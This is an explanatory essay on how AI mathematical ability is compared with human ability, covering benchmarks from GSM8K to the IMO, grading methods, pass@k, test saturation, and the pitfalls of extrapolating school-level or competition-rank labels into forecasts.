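# Comparing AI and human mathematical ability, and extrapolating the trend

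## Mathematics tests and what a human comparison claims

Researchers test the mathematical ability of AI systems and often report the results as comparisons with people. In 2021 OpenAI announced a language model that solved 55% of a set of school word problems, of which a small sample of children aged 9 to 12 solved 60%. In July 2026, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026), the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu each claimed full marks for a model on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, a score that seven of the 666 human contestants reached.

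Whether we can validly extrapolate from those two results to predict when machines will match professional mathematicians depends on what the tests contain, how examiners mark them, and which of several meanings of "human level" we use.

### The tests, from easiest to hardest

OpenAI's word problems came from GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) built it for *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* and thought that a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every problem. MATH is much harder. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) gathered its 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions for *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* and sorted them into five levels of difficulty.

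One of those competitions, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), is now also used to test AI systems. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) offers it to students who excelled in earlier rounds. They have three hours to answer 15 questions, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The next levels are national olympiads, such as the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), and then the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), all of which require contestants to write proofs. *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, uses a rough ten-point scale of school-competition difficulty and puts AIME problems between 2 and 6 and olympiad problems between 7 and 9.

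The Putnam competition is the undergraduate counterpart in North America. It has 12 proof problems worth 10 points each, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department, and entrants have six hours to solve them. Most entrants score very few points. MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026) reports a top score of 110 out of 120, an average of about 10 and a median of 2.

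FrontierMath is a set of original problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians and keeps mostly private. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1 to 3 as ranging from undergraduate problems to ones that suit an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. The corrected edition of June 2026 has 295 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 43 in Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

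The last group of tests uses problems taken from research. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid and Srivastava, 2026) gave several AI systems ten problems that had come up in the contributors' own work and that the contributors had solved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 questions from the list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all of them still open in August 2026. Mint reported in October 2026 that an internal OpenAI model had solved several hundred open problems outside formal tests.

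### What earns a mark

GSM8K, MATH, the AIME and FrontierMath all use final-answer grading, in which the examiner (usually a computer program) checks only the final number or expression. In one MATH problem, Tom has a red marble, a green one, a blue one and three identical yellow ones, and the solver must find how many different groups of two he can choose. The answer is 7: one pair of yellows plus six pairs of different colours. Someone who counts the six marbles and adds one without justification also gets the mark. Cobbe and colleagues found that some of their own system's solutions reached the correct answer by flawed reasoning. Test designers can at least make lucky guesses rare. A random guess on the AIME succeeds one time in a thousand, and in *FrontierMath*, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) wanted answers that a solver had less than a 1% chance of guessing without doing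 the mathematics.

Proof problems have no final number for a program to check, so an examiner marks the whole argument. Olympiad graders award 0 to 7 points per problem and give little partial credit. One problem in the 2025 USAMO asked for a proof that cupcakes arranged around a circle could be shared out without cutting any, so that each person got enough by their own valuation. The solution from xAI's Grok 4 Heavy proved only that this was possible if the cupcakes could be cut, and Epoch AI's evaluator did not know whether the argument could be repaired.

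Marks for proofs tend to bunch at the two ends of the scale. MAA's *Announcement of Winners* (2026) breaks down the marks of the 507 highest scorers in the Putnam competition of December 2025. On the second problem, 296 of them got 8 to 10 points, none got 4 to 7, 181 got 0 to 3, and 30 handed in nothing.

For research problems, grading is more like journal review. *First Proof, Second Batch*, from Harvard's Center of Mathematical Sciences and Applications, describes how referees at the center read the First Proof solutions blind and rated each as essentially flawless, publishable with minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected. Adamczewski and Bloom's test uses no referees and accepts only a proof or disproof in Lean, a formal language in which a computer program can check every step.

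The way a test is marked can greatly affect a model's score. In 2025 the standard Grok 4 model scored 88% on a composite of the AIME and two similar short-answer contests, but either 12% or 21%, depending on the prompt, when independent graders marked its proofs for that year's IMO. Some of that gap exists because the IMO problems are harder. But many of Grok 4's first responses also contained little more than a final answer, which is all the AIME requires but earns almost no marks at an olympiad.

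### One attempt or many

An AI model can take the same test many times, so its score depends on how attempts are counted. Pass@1 is the share of problems it solves in one attempt, and pass@k is the share it solves in at least one of k attempts. On Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro attempted 48 problems twice and solved six each time. It solved four problems in both runs and eight in at least one, so its pass@1 was 13% and its pass@2 was 17%.

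If a model solves a given problem with probability p on each independent attempt, it fails k times running with probability (1 − p)^k, and hence

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.1, ten attempts raise the chance of success from 10% to about 65%. The formula rarely fits a whole test, because p differs from problem to problem. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) describes 32 runs of GPT-5 on the problems of Tiers 1 to 3. A single run solved 29% of them. If every problem had a 29% chance of being solved on each attempt, the formula would put pass@32 above 99.9%, but it was actually 46%. So GPT-5 had a good chance on some problems and hardly any on most of the others. When Epoch AI ran it another 100 times on each of ten problems it had never solved, it solved none of them.

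Pass@k also requires someone with the answer key to pick out the successful attempt, whereas a student in an examination hands in one paper. Cobbe and colleagues used an intermediate method in 2021. Their system wrote 100 candidate solutions to each problem, a second model ranked them, and the system submitted the top-ranked one, which was marked as a single answer.

### When a test stops separating

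A test is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. By November 2024, leading models scored above 90% on both GSM8K and MATH, as Besiroglu and colleagues noted, while none of the six models they tried could solve more than 2% of FrontierMath. Differences between those models' GSM8K scores would have mostly reflected careless mistakes by the models and errors in the test itself. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that under 2% of their problems contained serious errors, so the test portion of about 1,000 problems could have up to 20.

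One of the sample problems printed in their paper appears to have a wrong answer in its key. Six people share 36 cans of soda; three people drink three cans each, two drink four each, and one drinks five. That makes 22 cans, so 14 are left. The printed solution adds an extra 3 to the cans drunk and gets 11 left. A program grading against that key would mark a correct answer wrong, and a few such problems are enough to change the ranking of models that score near the top of the scale.

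Tests also can't measure differences in ability among people who all score zero. At the 2025 Putnam, 1,712 of 4,329 participants, about two in five, did so.

### Points, ranks and distances

An ordinal scale gives only an order, as with finishing positions in a race, where the gap between first and second may be a tenth of a second or a minute. On an interval scale, equal differences in the number mean equal differences in the thing measured, as with degrees Celsius. Describing the rate of a machine's progress requires something like an interval scale, and it is not obvious that points or ranks in a mathematics competition provide one.

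The MAA's score-to-rank table for the 2025 Putnam illustrates the difficulty. A hypothetical machine scores zero in its first year and gains 20 points every year after that.

| Year | Points | Rank among 4,329 | Places gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2,618 | – |
| 2 | 20 | 770 | 1,848 |
| 3 | 40 | 231 | 539 |
| 4 | 60 | 64 | 167 |
| 5 | 80 | 19 | 45 |
| 6 | 100 | 4 | 15 |

Results on the same six papers can show steady, slowing or accelerating progress, depending on the measure. Progress is perfectly steady when measured in points, but has nearly stopped by the sixth year when measured in places gained. The rank is divided by about 3.5 each year until the last, when it is divided by almost 5, which might suggest that progress is speeding up.

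Points on a test are not equal units, because some are much harder to earn than others. The first ten points on a Putnam paper usually come from an easy problem, such as the opening question, on which 412 of the 507 top scorers got full marks. The last ten have to come from a problem like the sixth, on which only six of those 507 got full marks. Difficulty labels are not equal units either, so although a level 4 problem in MATH is harder than a level 2 problem, there is no reason to think it is twice as hard.

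### Three claims under one name

"Human level" can mean at least three things. The most modest is the score claim, that the machine gets the same score as a given person on a particular test. The rank claim is that few people would score higher. The work claim is that the machine can do the mathematical work that the person does. Journalists easily move from one claim to the next because a person who does well at an olympiad is usually good at other mathematics too.

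In an invented example, Ana, a doctoral student in number theory, and M, a language model, take the same AIME with the same time limit and no calculator. Each gets 12 of the 15 questions right, so the score claim holds. If only 2% of the entrants did better, the rank claim also holds among entrants, who are already a selected group. It would presumably hold for the general population too, most of whom have never tried an AIME.

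In a month of research, Ana computes small cases until she suspects a pattern, finds a counterexample, weakens her conjecture and proves the weaker version with a technique from another field. M computes any case she names faster than she can, but its conjectures are known theorems reworded, and its long proofs have gaps that it does not detect. The score claim is therefore true of M, but the work claim is false. The AIME result could not have shown this, because no question on the exam required a conjecture or a proof. Epoch AI mentions the same omission in its evaluation of a real model, Grok 4. It had no way to measure whether a model can make interesting conjectures, generalise existing results, or apply a technique to a field that looks unrelated.

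A model and a person can also earn the same mark by different methods. A one-point question on the 2025 AIME is about the fourth-quadrant point where the parabola y = x² − 4 meets its image under a 60° rotation about the origin. Language models write out the equation of the rotated curve, substitute, and solve a quartic. A sharp contestant may notice that reflecting the parabola in a certain straight line gives the same image, and then only has to find where that line crosses the original parabola.

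The work claim can also be true despite a low score. Ana's supervisor, decades away from her last contest, might solve only 7 of 15 problems in three hours and still be able to do everything that M cannot. Evidence about work has to come from sources closer to the work itself. For instance, Epoch AI's *AI in math* tracks acknowledgements in mathematics preprints. In August 2026, 25% acknowledged AI use, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. These figures don't show that a machine could hold a mathematician's job, but they are more direct evidence on that question than a contest score.

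### From scores to a date

Suppose a model scored 30% on a test in 2024 and 50% in 2025, and that doctoral students in mathematics average 90%. If its score keeps rising by 20 points a year, the model will reach 90% in 2027, and someone might conclude that it will do doctoral-level mathematics by then. This argument has five premises.

1. The test measures the ability of interest. Its problems have to stand in for the mathematics that doctoral students do.
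2. People and machines sat it under comparable conditions, with similar time, tools, number of attempts and marking.
3. Equal scores mean equal ability, so that 90% from the model reflects the same competence as 90% from the students.
4. Distances on the scale mean something. The climb from 70% to 90% has to be as long as the climb from 30% to 50%, or the forecaster has to know how much longer it is.
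5. The measured rate will continue, in this case for two more years.

The conclusion is a date when AI will reach some human level, and the premises a forecaster needs depend on which claim the date is for. A date for the work claim needs all five premises, but a forecaster who only wants to predict when AI will match a human score on the same test doesn't need the ones about the ability of interest and about equal ability.

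A trend can also be extrapolated over model size instead of time. Hendrycks and colleagues extended a log-linear trend, in which accuracy rises by a fixed amount each time the model grows by a fixed factor, and calculated that a model would need around 10^35 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) to reach 40% on MATH. To turn that figure into a date, a forecaster must also predict how fast models will grow and assume that the relation between size and accuracy will hold.

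## Matching a score to a school year or a degree

To predict when a model will reach human level on a test, a forecaster first has to know what score counts as human level. The simplest method is to give the test to some people, find those who score about as well as the model, and give the model their label. If twelve-year-olds average 60% and the model also gets 60%, it is said to do mathematics "at the level of a twelve-year-old". Even people who have never seen the test understand this label. But its meaning depends on who took the test, and the best-known labels are based on very few people.

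### The people behind the labels

In 2021, OpenAI announced that its system solved about 90% as many math problems as children did. The system scored 55%, while a small sample of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60%. OpenAI did not say how many children were in the sample.

Children learn a lot of arithmetic between nine and twelve. If the nine-year-olds averaged 40% and the twelve-year-olds 80%, with the other ages evenly spaced between them, the system did about as well as a ten-year-old. But if every age group averaged 60%, it did slightly worse than all of them. Cobbe and colleagues also thought a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every problem, so it would have been equally fair to report that the system could solve little more than half of the problems such a student can.

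For the harder MATH problems, we at least know who the human test-takers were. Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 randomly chosen problems to six university students, who had one hour and had to calculate by hand.

| Participant | Solved out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Computer science PhD student who does not like mathematics | 8 |
| Ambivalent about mathematics | 13 |
| Likes mathematics | 14 |
| Likes mathematics | 15 |
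| Perfect score on an earlier-round school contest, several times at the USAMO | 18 |
| Three-time IMO gold medallist | 18 |

The models of the time, versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3, scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. "PhD student: 40%" and "IMO gold medallist: 90%" later became popular reference levels, although each is one person's score on 20 problems. Someone who gets 8 of 20 random problems right could plausibly have a success rate of 19% to 64% on the full set (95% confidence interval), and that range doesn't account for differences between PhD students. The test did not separate the gold medallist from the USAMO contestant, and the medallist's only mistakes were small arithmetic slips.

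The same six people's scores can also support very different labels for an AI's score. In Situational Awareness' *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, says GPT-4 scored 42.5% on MATH before its release in 2023. That is slightly better than the PhD student. But the six participants, all university students, averaged 72%, so GPT-4 could also be described as far below the average university student. Aschenbrenner chose the PhD student as his comparison and called a score of around 50% "already quite good".

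The SAT, the American college admission test, has a much better human sample because more than a million students take it every year. According to Mint, OpenAI's top model of 2023 scored 700 out of 800 on the mathematics section. This is a strong score for a student finishing school, though many students who don't plan to study mathematics score higher.

In the same year, Frieder, Pinchetti and colleagues put both ChatGPT and GPT-4 "well below the level of a graduate student" in *Mathematical Capabilities of ChatGPT*. They collected 709 prompts, including exercises from textbooks on topology and functional analysis, proofs with missing steps, olympiad problems, integrals and requests for definitions. Experts rated the answers from 1 to 5. One exercise asked for a proof that if two sets A and B are compact (in the plane, this means closed and bounded), then so is the set of all sums of a point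 in A and a point in B. ChatGPT answered that the claim was false and gave as a counterexample two line segments that add up to a filled square. But a filled square is compact, and the answer got a 2.

Frieder and colleagues set the pass mark at 3.5, halfway between the lowest rating for an answer that showed at least an understanding of the question and the highest possible rating. The first version of ChatGPT they tested averaged 3.20. GPT-4 averaged 4.15 on 170 prompts, ten from each of 17 files. It passed on every file except the olympiad problems and one chapter of functional analysis, though it only barely passed some of the other chapters from textbooks at the same level.

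So their verdict on GPT-4 at graduate level relies heavily on ten exercises from one chapter, and on a pass mark they chose themselves instead of the marks of real students. The label still has some value, since mathematicians have a fair idea of what a graduate student would write, but it is an expert judgement, which is a different kind of evidence from a matched score.

### Why one model gets several labels

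In 2023 there was some evidence for describing GPT-4 as slightly better than a PhD student, about as good as a strong school-leaver, and well below a graduate student. These descriptions conflict because we are used to labelling people, who tend to learn mathematical skills in a certain order. Schools teach arithmetic before algebra and algebra before proofs, so a pupil who can solve quadratic equations can almost certainly add fractions. A single total score is therefore a good guide to what else the pupil can do.

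A language model's training imposes no such order. The resulting profile of strengths and weaknesses is unlike any person's, and a model that solves hard problems may still fail easier ones. Researchers call this jaggedness. In the following invented example, two groups of pupils and a model take a test with three parts worth 20 points each.

| | Arithmetic | Algebra | Proofs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
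| Average sixth-grader | 15 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Average ninth-grader | 19 | 14 | 3 | 36 |
| Model | 13 | 19 | 4 | 36 |

The model's total score is at a ninth-grade level, but it would place below sixth grade on a test with only arithmetic and above ninth on one with only algebra. Someone who relies on the ninth-grade label and has the model do a shop's accounts will be disappointed, because it makes more arithmetic mistakes than any ninth-grader with the same total.

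Real models of the period had profiles like this. Frieder and colleagues found that ChatGPT was good at stating mathematical facts but averaged only 2.51 on integrals, even though a specialised system had solved nearly all the integrals in a similar collection. GPT-4 still made mistakes in apparently simple calculations. Around the time OpenAI's model got 700 on the SAT, according to Mint, AI tools were famously unable to count the letter r in "strawberry".

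### One school stage per generation

If each model generation gets a school label, the labels seem to form a ladder, and it is tempting to read off the next rung. Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay contains an influential version of this argument. His conclusion was that AI would probably outperform PhDs and the best experts in a field by the end of 2027. The steps are roughly these:

1. GPT-2 (2019) was about as capable as a preschooler, GPT-3 (2020) as an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 (2023) as a smart high-school student.
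2. More computing power and better methods caused this climb. From GPT-2 to GPT-4, "effective compute", which combines the amount of computation in training with the efficiency of the algorithms, grew by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Developers also removed obstacles that had kept models from using what they had learned, for example by letting them reason step by step.
3. Effective compute will grow by another 3 to 6 orders of magnitude by the end of 2027, with a best guess of 5, and developers will remove more obstacles.
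4. Similar growth in these inputs will produce a similar climb in ability.
5. A climb as long as the one from preschool to high school, starting from high school, ends at the level of PhDs and experts or above it.

The first premise is weaker than it looks because the early labels don't come from matched scores. Aschenbrenner asked what people found impressive about each model when it came out, and at what age a child would impress us by doing the same. In the best of ten attempts, GPT-2 could write a half-coherent paragraph about the American Civil War, which no preschooler can do, but it had trouble counting to five, which many preschoolers can do. The label "preschooler" therefore understates its writing and overstates its counting. GPT-4's label has better support, since the model beat most high-school students on many of their own exams. Aschenbrenner himself called the comparison with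 people flawed and GPT-4 uneven, but he attributed most of the unevenness to obstacles that developers could remove.

The second and third premises are about inputs, and a forecaster could accept both without using school labels. The fourth is that the relation between inputs and ability will hold. Epoch AI has some evidence on a related question, whether the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was as big as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. It compared the models' time horizons, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-4's time horizon was 36 times GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's. That is about 5.2 doublings and then 4.6, so by this measure the second step was about nine tenths as big as the first.

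That is good evidence that progress had not stalled after GPT-4. But it doesn't support equating either step with one stage of school, because METR's tasks mostly involve software and nobody has measured how much a child's time horizon grows between elementary and high school.

Ordinary benchmarks were even less help with this comparison. Most benchmarks on which GPT-3 had scored meaningfully above zero were saturated before GPT-5 came out, so Epoch AI had to use different tests for the two steps. It also picked widely cited tests on which the older model had struggled, which left a better model plenty of room to gain. Epoch AI warned that percentage points may be harder to gain near the top of a test than in the middle.

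I think the fifth premise is the weakest. Aschenbrenner remarks that AI has been developing about three times as fast as a child. That fits the past, since a child needs about 12 years to get from preschool to the end of high school and the models took four. Another four years at that pace would take the models from the level of a 17-year-old to that of a 29-year-old, about the age at which many people finish a doctorate. But most 29-year-olds are no better at mathematics than they were at 17, and many are worse. School years roughly track ability because nearly everyone takes the same classes in the same order, whereas only a few people start a doctorate, and they specialise. Because the later stages differ in kind from the earlier ones, "another climb of the same length" has no clear meaning.

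In mathematics, the forecast has so far held up better than the comparison to school levels would justify. According to Mint, OpenAI's internal model solved several hundred open problems, which at least shows that AI can outdo experts on some research questions. A forecast based on growth in computing power can be right even if GPT-2 was never comparable to a preschooler.

### The grasshopper problem

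A label can be badly wrong even when the score behind it is impressive, as a case from early 2025 shows. When OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25% on FrontierMath, David Matolcsi, a Hungarian former IMO silver medallist, asked Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, what he made of it. Glazer was also shocked, and expected o3 to "crush the IMO" with an easy gold medal. The inference seems natural, because a person who can answer a quarter of a problem set ranging from undergraduate level to research should find a school competition manageable.

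The public could not use o3 yet, but it could use a smaller model, o3-mini, which OpenAI reported scored 32% on FrontierMath with the help of a programming tool. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* (Matolcsi, 2025) describes testing o3-mini on problems that require proofs, mostly from KöMaL, a Hungarian monthly contest for high-school students. As far as Matolcsi knew, o3-mini could not solve a single recent IMO problem.

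Jumpy jumps around on the positive integers and visits each of them exactly once. Can the lengths of his jumps also include every positive integer exactly once?

The answer is yes, and the proof relies on there always being free space further to the right. After any number of jumps, let a be the smallest number Jumpy has not visited, and d the smallest jump length he has not used. He jumps far to the right, past every number he has visited, and then back to a. If he goes far enough, both jumps are longer than d and all earlier jumps, and they differ from each other because he did not start from a. Then he jumps even further to the right, followed by a jump of length d to the right. He repeats this forever, skipping the last jump in any round where it isn't needed.

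Starting from 1, he could go to 4, 2, 10 and 11, with jumps of 3, 2, 8 and 1. The smallest unvisited number is now 3 and the smallest unused length is 4, so he continues to 30, 3, 60 and 64, with jumps of 19, 27, 57 and 4. Each round adds the smallest missing number and the smallest missing length, so every number and every length eventually appears, and none appears twice.

Slater and Vélez had already proved a more general theorem in *Permutations of the positive integers with restrictions on the sequence of differences* (1977), in which we can choose in advance how many times each jump length occurs. The problem is difficult for a pupil because the most obvious rule doesn't lead to a proof. Under that rule, Jumpy always goes to the smallest unvisited number that gives him a new jump length. According to OEIS, an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, Slater and Vélez proved that this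 path visits every number but could only conjecture that it uses every length.

Four ninth-graders and one eighth-grader in Hungary solved the problem in December 2024. o3-mini failed every time Matolcsi tried it, and consistently got even the yes-or-no answer wrong. A FrontierMath contributor replied to Matolcsi's essay that the problem was easy and very standard, and took o3-mini's failure as a sign that it is hard to predict which problems a model will solve.

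Another reader gave the problem to a Gemini model, which also answered that no such path existed and gave the same answer after being shown the official solution. Its answer was based on the mistaken assumption that the share of numbers Jumpy has visited must approach 100%. In the example above, he has visited only 9 of the first 64 numbers after eight jumps. That share can keep falling even though he eventually reaches every number.

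### What "8th grade" meant

Matolcsi estimated that o3-mini did mathematics at about an 8th-grade level, by which he meant about as well as the best eighth-grader in Hungary would do. He put o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI model, at 7th grade. He also compared o3-mini with himself at that age. In the relevant KöMaL contest, students have a month to solve six out of eight problems. o3-mini solved about 40% of the 5-point problems and very few of the hardest ones, which are worth 6. In ninth grade, Matolcsi almost always solved the 5-point problems, in about an hour each. An average eighth-grader would probably solve few or none of the 5-point problems, so anyone who takes "8th-grade level" to mean the level of an average eighth-grader will badly underestimate the model.

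Matolcsi attributed the gap between o3-mini's strong results on FrontierMath and its poor results on KöMaL mainly to final-answer grading. He had helped to select problems for competitions that only accept numbers as answers, and found it surprisingly hard to come up with creative ones. He thought the main idea of an AIME problem is almost always obvious to someone who has seen enough similar problems, and the difficulty is calculating correctly in about 12 minutes. FrontierMath's designers tried hard to avoid this, but he suspected that many of their problems still needed more knowledge and calculation than ideas. OpenAI's figures fit this suspicion. o3-mini solved 28% of what was then the hardest tier, hardly less than its overall 32%, which is strange if the tiers measure how good a mathematician one has to be. However, in Epoch AI's tests, the same model scored much higher on the easiest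 tier than on the others.

Glazer suggested a different cause in the comments. He had seen the extremely long reasoning behind the high-scoring o3-mini run. The model questioned its own reasoning, caught many of its errors, and backtracked until it found an approach it was confident in. He was fairly sure that the public could not get such performance from o3-mini. Matolcsi had used the ordinary chat interface and a few attempts per problem. This surprised him, and he accepted that longer reasoning helped more than he had thought, but he still didn't know what a score of 32% implied about proofs.

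The grasshopper failure and the 32% came from very different set-ups, which explains only part of the puzzle. In Epoch AI's own run, under less generous conditions, the public version still solved 11% of FrontierMath. A person who could solve that many of those problems would almost certainly not need a hint for the Jumpy problem.

Matolcsi concluded from o3-mini's results that he and Glazer had expected too much of o3. Later models did win gold medals at the olympiad, as Mint recounts, but at the time nobody could have predicted that from the FrontierMath score. Matolcsi wondered what he would conclude if the next model scored 60%. That model might have moved from 8th grade to 9th grade in proofs. Or o3-mini might already have solved all the problems that needed no real ideas, in which case a model that gained the next 30 points would have reached the level of a researcher. He could not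 tell which, and planned to wait for the model and try it on a few problems himself.

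## Ranking machines among human competitors

School labels are based on small or unknown human samples. Competitions provide much better data, because hundreds or thousands of people take the same paper and the organisers publish their marks. Those marks can be used to work out where a machine's score would have ranked, but only among the people who took part.

### From points to medals

The International Mathematical Olympiad has six problems worth 7 points each, which contestants attempt in two sessions of four and a half hours. A jury sets the medal cut-offs after marking. *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (Myers, 2026) describes the rule the jury follows. At most half of the contestants may win a medal, unless two thirds of the jury agree to more, and golds, silvers and bronzes should be roughly in the ratio 1:2:3, so about one contestant in twelve wins gold.

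Ties can prevent the jury from giving medals to exactly half the contestants. In 2026 there were 666 contestants, so the jury should have given out 333 medals. But 36 people tied on 16 points around the halfway mark, so the jury had to choose between 313 medals and 349. It chose 349, which made 16 points the cut-off for bronze. The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) gives the other cut-offs as 29 for gold and 23 for silver.

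The ranks and percentages below come from the International Mathematical Olympiad's *Team Score Distribution* (2026) and the matching pages for other teams.

| Points in 2026 | Rank among 666 | Contestants who scored no higher | Medal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 1 | 100% | Gold |
| 36 | 14 | 98% | Gold |
| 29 | 40 | 94% | Gold |
| 26 | 90 | 87% | Silver |
| 22 | 161 | 76% | Bronze |
| 16 | 314 | 53% | Bronze |
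| 12 | 440 | 34% | None |

A single problem can move someone a long way up this table. Two members of the British team had identical marks on every problem except the second. The one who solved it came 40th and won gold, and the other came 161st and won bronze.

The score needed for the same medal can also vary widely from year to year. Gold took 29 points in 2024 and 2026, but 35 in 2025. That year, 46 contestants scored exactly 35, so the jury had to give gold to all of them or to none. It included them, which raised the number of golds from 26 to 72 among 630 contestants.

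### The people in the ranking

Olympiad contestants are under 20, and each country may send only six, so they are neither a random sample of teenagers nor the best 666 in the world. China's lowest-placed contestant in 2026 came 28th, according to the International Mathematical Olympiad, so the seventh-best pupil in China would probably have beaten most of the field. Of the seven contestants with full marks, three were from China, two from the United States and one from Britain.

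Professional mathematicians don't take part, so a machine that ranks first has only outperformed well-trained school pupils at solving six problems under time pressure.

The same model can look superhuman or mediocre depending on which people it is compared with. *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on newly released competitions, reports that the top models of 2025 outperformed the top 1% of human participants, yet models scored below 40% on that year's olympiad. These results are compatible, since many people could achieve both. An olympiad score below 40% means at most 16 points, which was the median in 2026, and the median olympiad contestant would surely be near the top of an ordinary school competition.

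### Silver, gold and full marks

The best-known machine results at the olympiad went from silver to gold to full marks in three years.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think; an unreleased OpenAI model | Huawei's Celia; Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 |
| Points | 28 | 35 each | 42 each |
| Gold cut-off | 29 | 35 | 29 |
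| Human golds | 58 of 609 | 72 of 630 | 55 of 666 |
| Rank the score would have earned | 59th | 27th | 1st |
| Time | Minutes to three days per problem | 4.5 hours per session, according to Google | A set limit |

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google's two systems together solved four problems and missed gold by a point. According to Google's account on Simon Willison's weblog, people first translated the problems into a formal language, and the systems then solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on others. A human contestant could not have worked this way. Google had two outside mathematicians mark the proofs, including the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers.

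The 2025 systems worked under conditions much closer to those of human contestants. Google said that Deep Think worked entirely in ordinary language and kept to the official time limit, according to The Express Tribune. Dawn reported that Google quoted the olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, who confirmed Deep Think's 35 points and said the graders had found most of the solutions easy to follow. OpenAI did not take part in the official programme for AI companies and organised its own grading, according to The Sizzle. Neither company's system got full marks that year, though five human contestants did.

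Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called his company's result officially graded and certified. *IMO 2025* (2025), a first-hand account of the event, objects to that kind of language because consulting a couple of coordinators is very different from having solutions marked through channels that all the officials endorse. Dolinar said that the olympiad could not validate how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had helped. Selective reporting is also a problem, which *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* touches on. A company can withhold a bad result, while contestants' marks are published even when they score zero on a problem.

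Most of the public evidence for the 2026 results comes from the two companies' own announcements. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reported Xiaohongshu's result on 22 July, and Huawei announced its own the same day. According to The Straits Times, the companies received the problems only after the contestants had finished. Xiaohongshu said that it allowed no human intervention and that the olympiad's organisers graded the solutions. The organisers' closing notice, *IMO 2026 Concludes in Shanghai* (International Mathematical Olympiad, 2026), does not mention AI, but they published it before the companies announced anything, and mainly to congratulate the pupils, so the omission is weak evidence against the claim.

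Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to four more models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported 42 points for each. These scores are less trustworthy than official ones because the graders were AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude, according to Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026), and an AI grader may miss the same gaps in a proof that an AI contestant does. Cheaper models did worse. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* (2026), a blog post from a software company, lists 21 points for GLM 5.2 and 16 for a small Qwen model, which equals the median contestant's score.

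The best machine score rose by 7 points, the value of one problem, each year from 2024 to 2026, but the exams were not equally hard. The 28 points scored in 2024 included a problem harder than any of the five that earned 35 points in 2025. The score cannot rise further, because the maximum is 42.

### What one hard problem can hide

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) compares problems from different years using the Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS). Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, rates problems on this scale in steps of five up to 50. An olympiad usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. Chen rated the six problems of 2025, in order, at 5, 20, 25, 15, 15 and 50. Only one earlier olympiad since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or lower, and only two earlier problems had been rated 50.

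Epoch AI argued that this lopsided paper gave the models almost no chance to show anything new. They solved the five easier problems, but AI could already solve problems of that difficulty:

- In May 2025, Google had reported that Deep Think solved a problem rated 30 from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already public, solved the olympiad problem rated 25 in at least one of four attempts. In each attempt it wrote 32 solutions and chose between them itself.
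- AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 in 2024, although its proof was not very insightful.

None of the AI systems solved the sixth problem, which was also too hard for nearly all the human contestants. According to TBPN Digest's *Human teenagers outscored Google DeepMind and OpenAI at the International Math Olympiad* (2025), 569 of the 630 contestants scored zero on it and six solved it completely.

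The problem is easy to state. Someone places rectangular tiles on a grid of 2025 by 2025 squares, without overlaps, so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. What is the smallest number of tiles? An obvious idea is to leave the squares on a diagonal uncovered. On a 4 by 4 grid this takes six tiles, three on each side of the diagonal. But five are enough if the gaps go elsewhere (each letter is one tile and each dot is a gap):

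```
A . B B
A E E .
. E E C
D D . C
```

On the full grid, the diagonal arrangement needs 4,048 tiles, and the minimum is 2,112. A contestant has to find an arrangement that uses 2,112 tiles and prove that no arrangement uses fewer. As far as Epoch AI could tell from the marks, no AI system even found the right number.

Suppose machine A can solve every problem rated up to 30, and machine B can solve every problem rated up to 45. On the 2025 paper, both would score 35 points and win gold. On a more typical paper, with problems rated 5, 20, 35, 10, 25 and 45, A would score 28 points and B would score 42. A forecaster who saw only the 2025 results would not know whether a gold medalist was as strong as B or only as strong as A.

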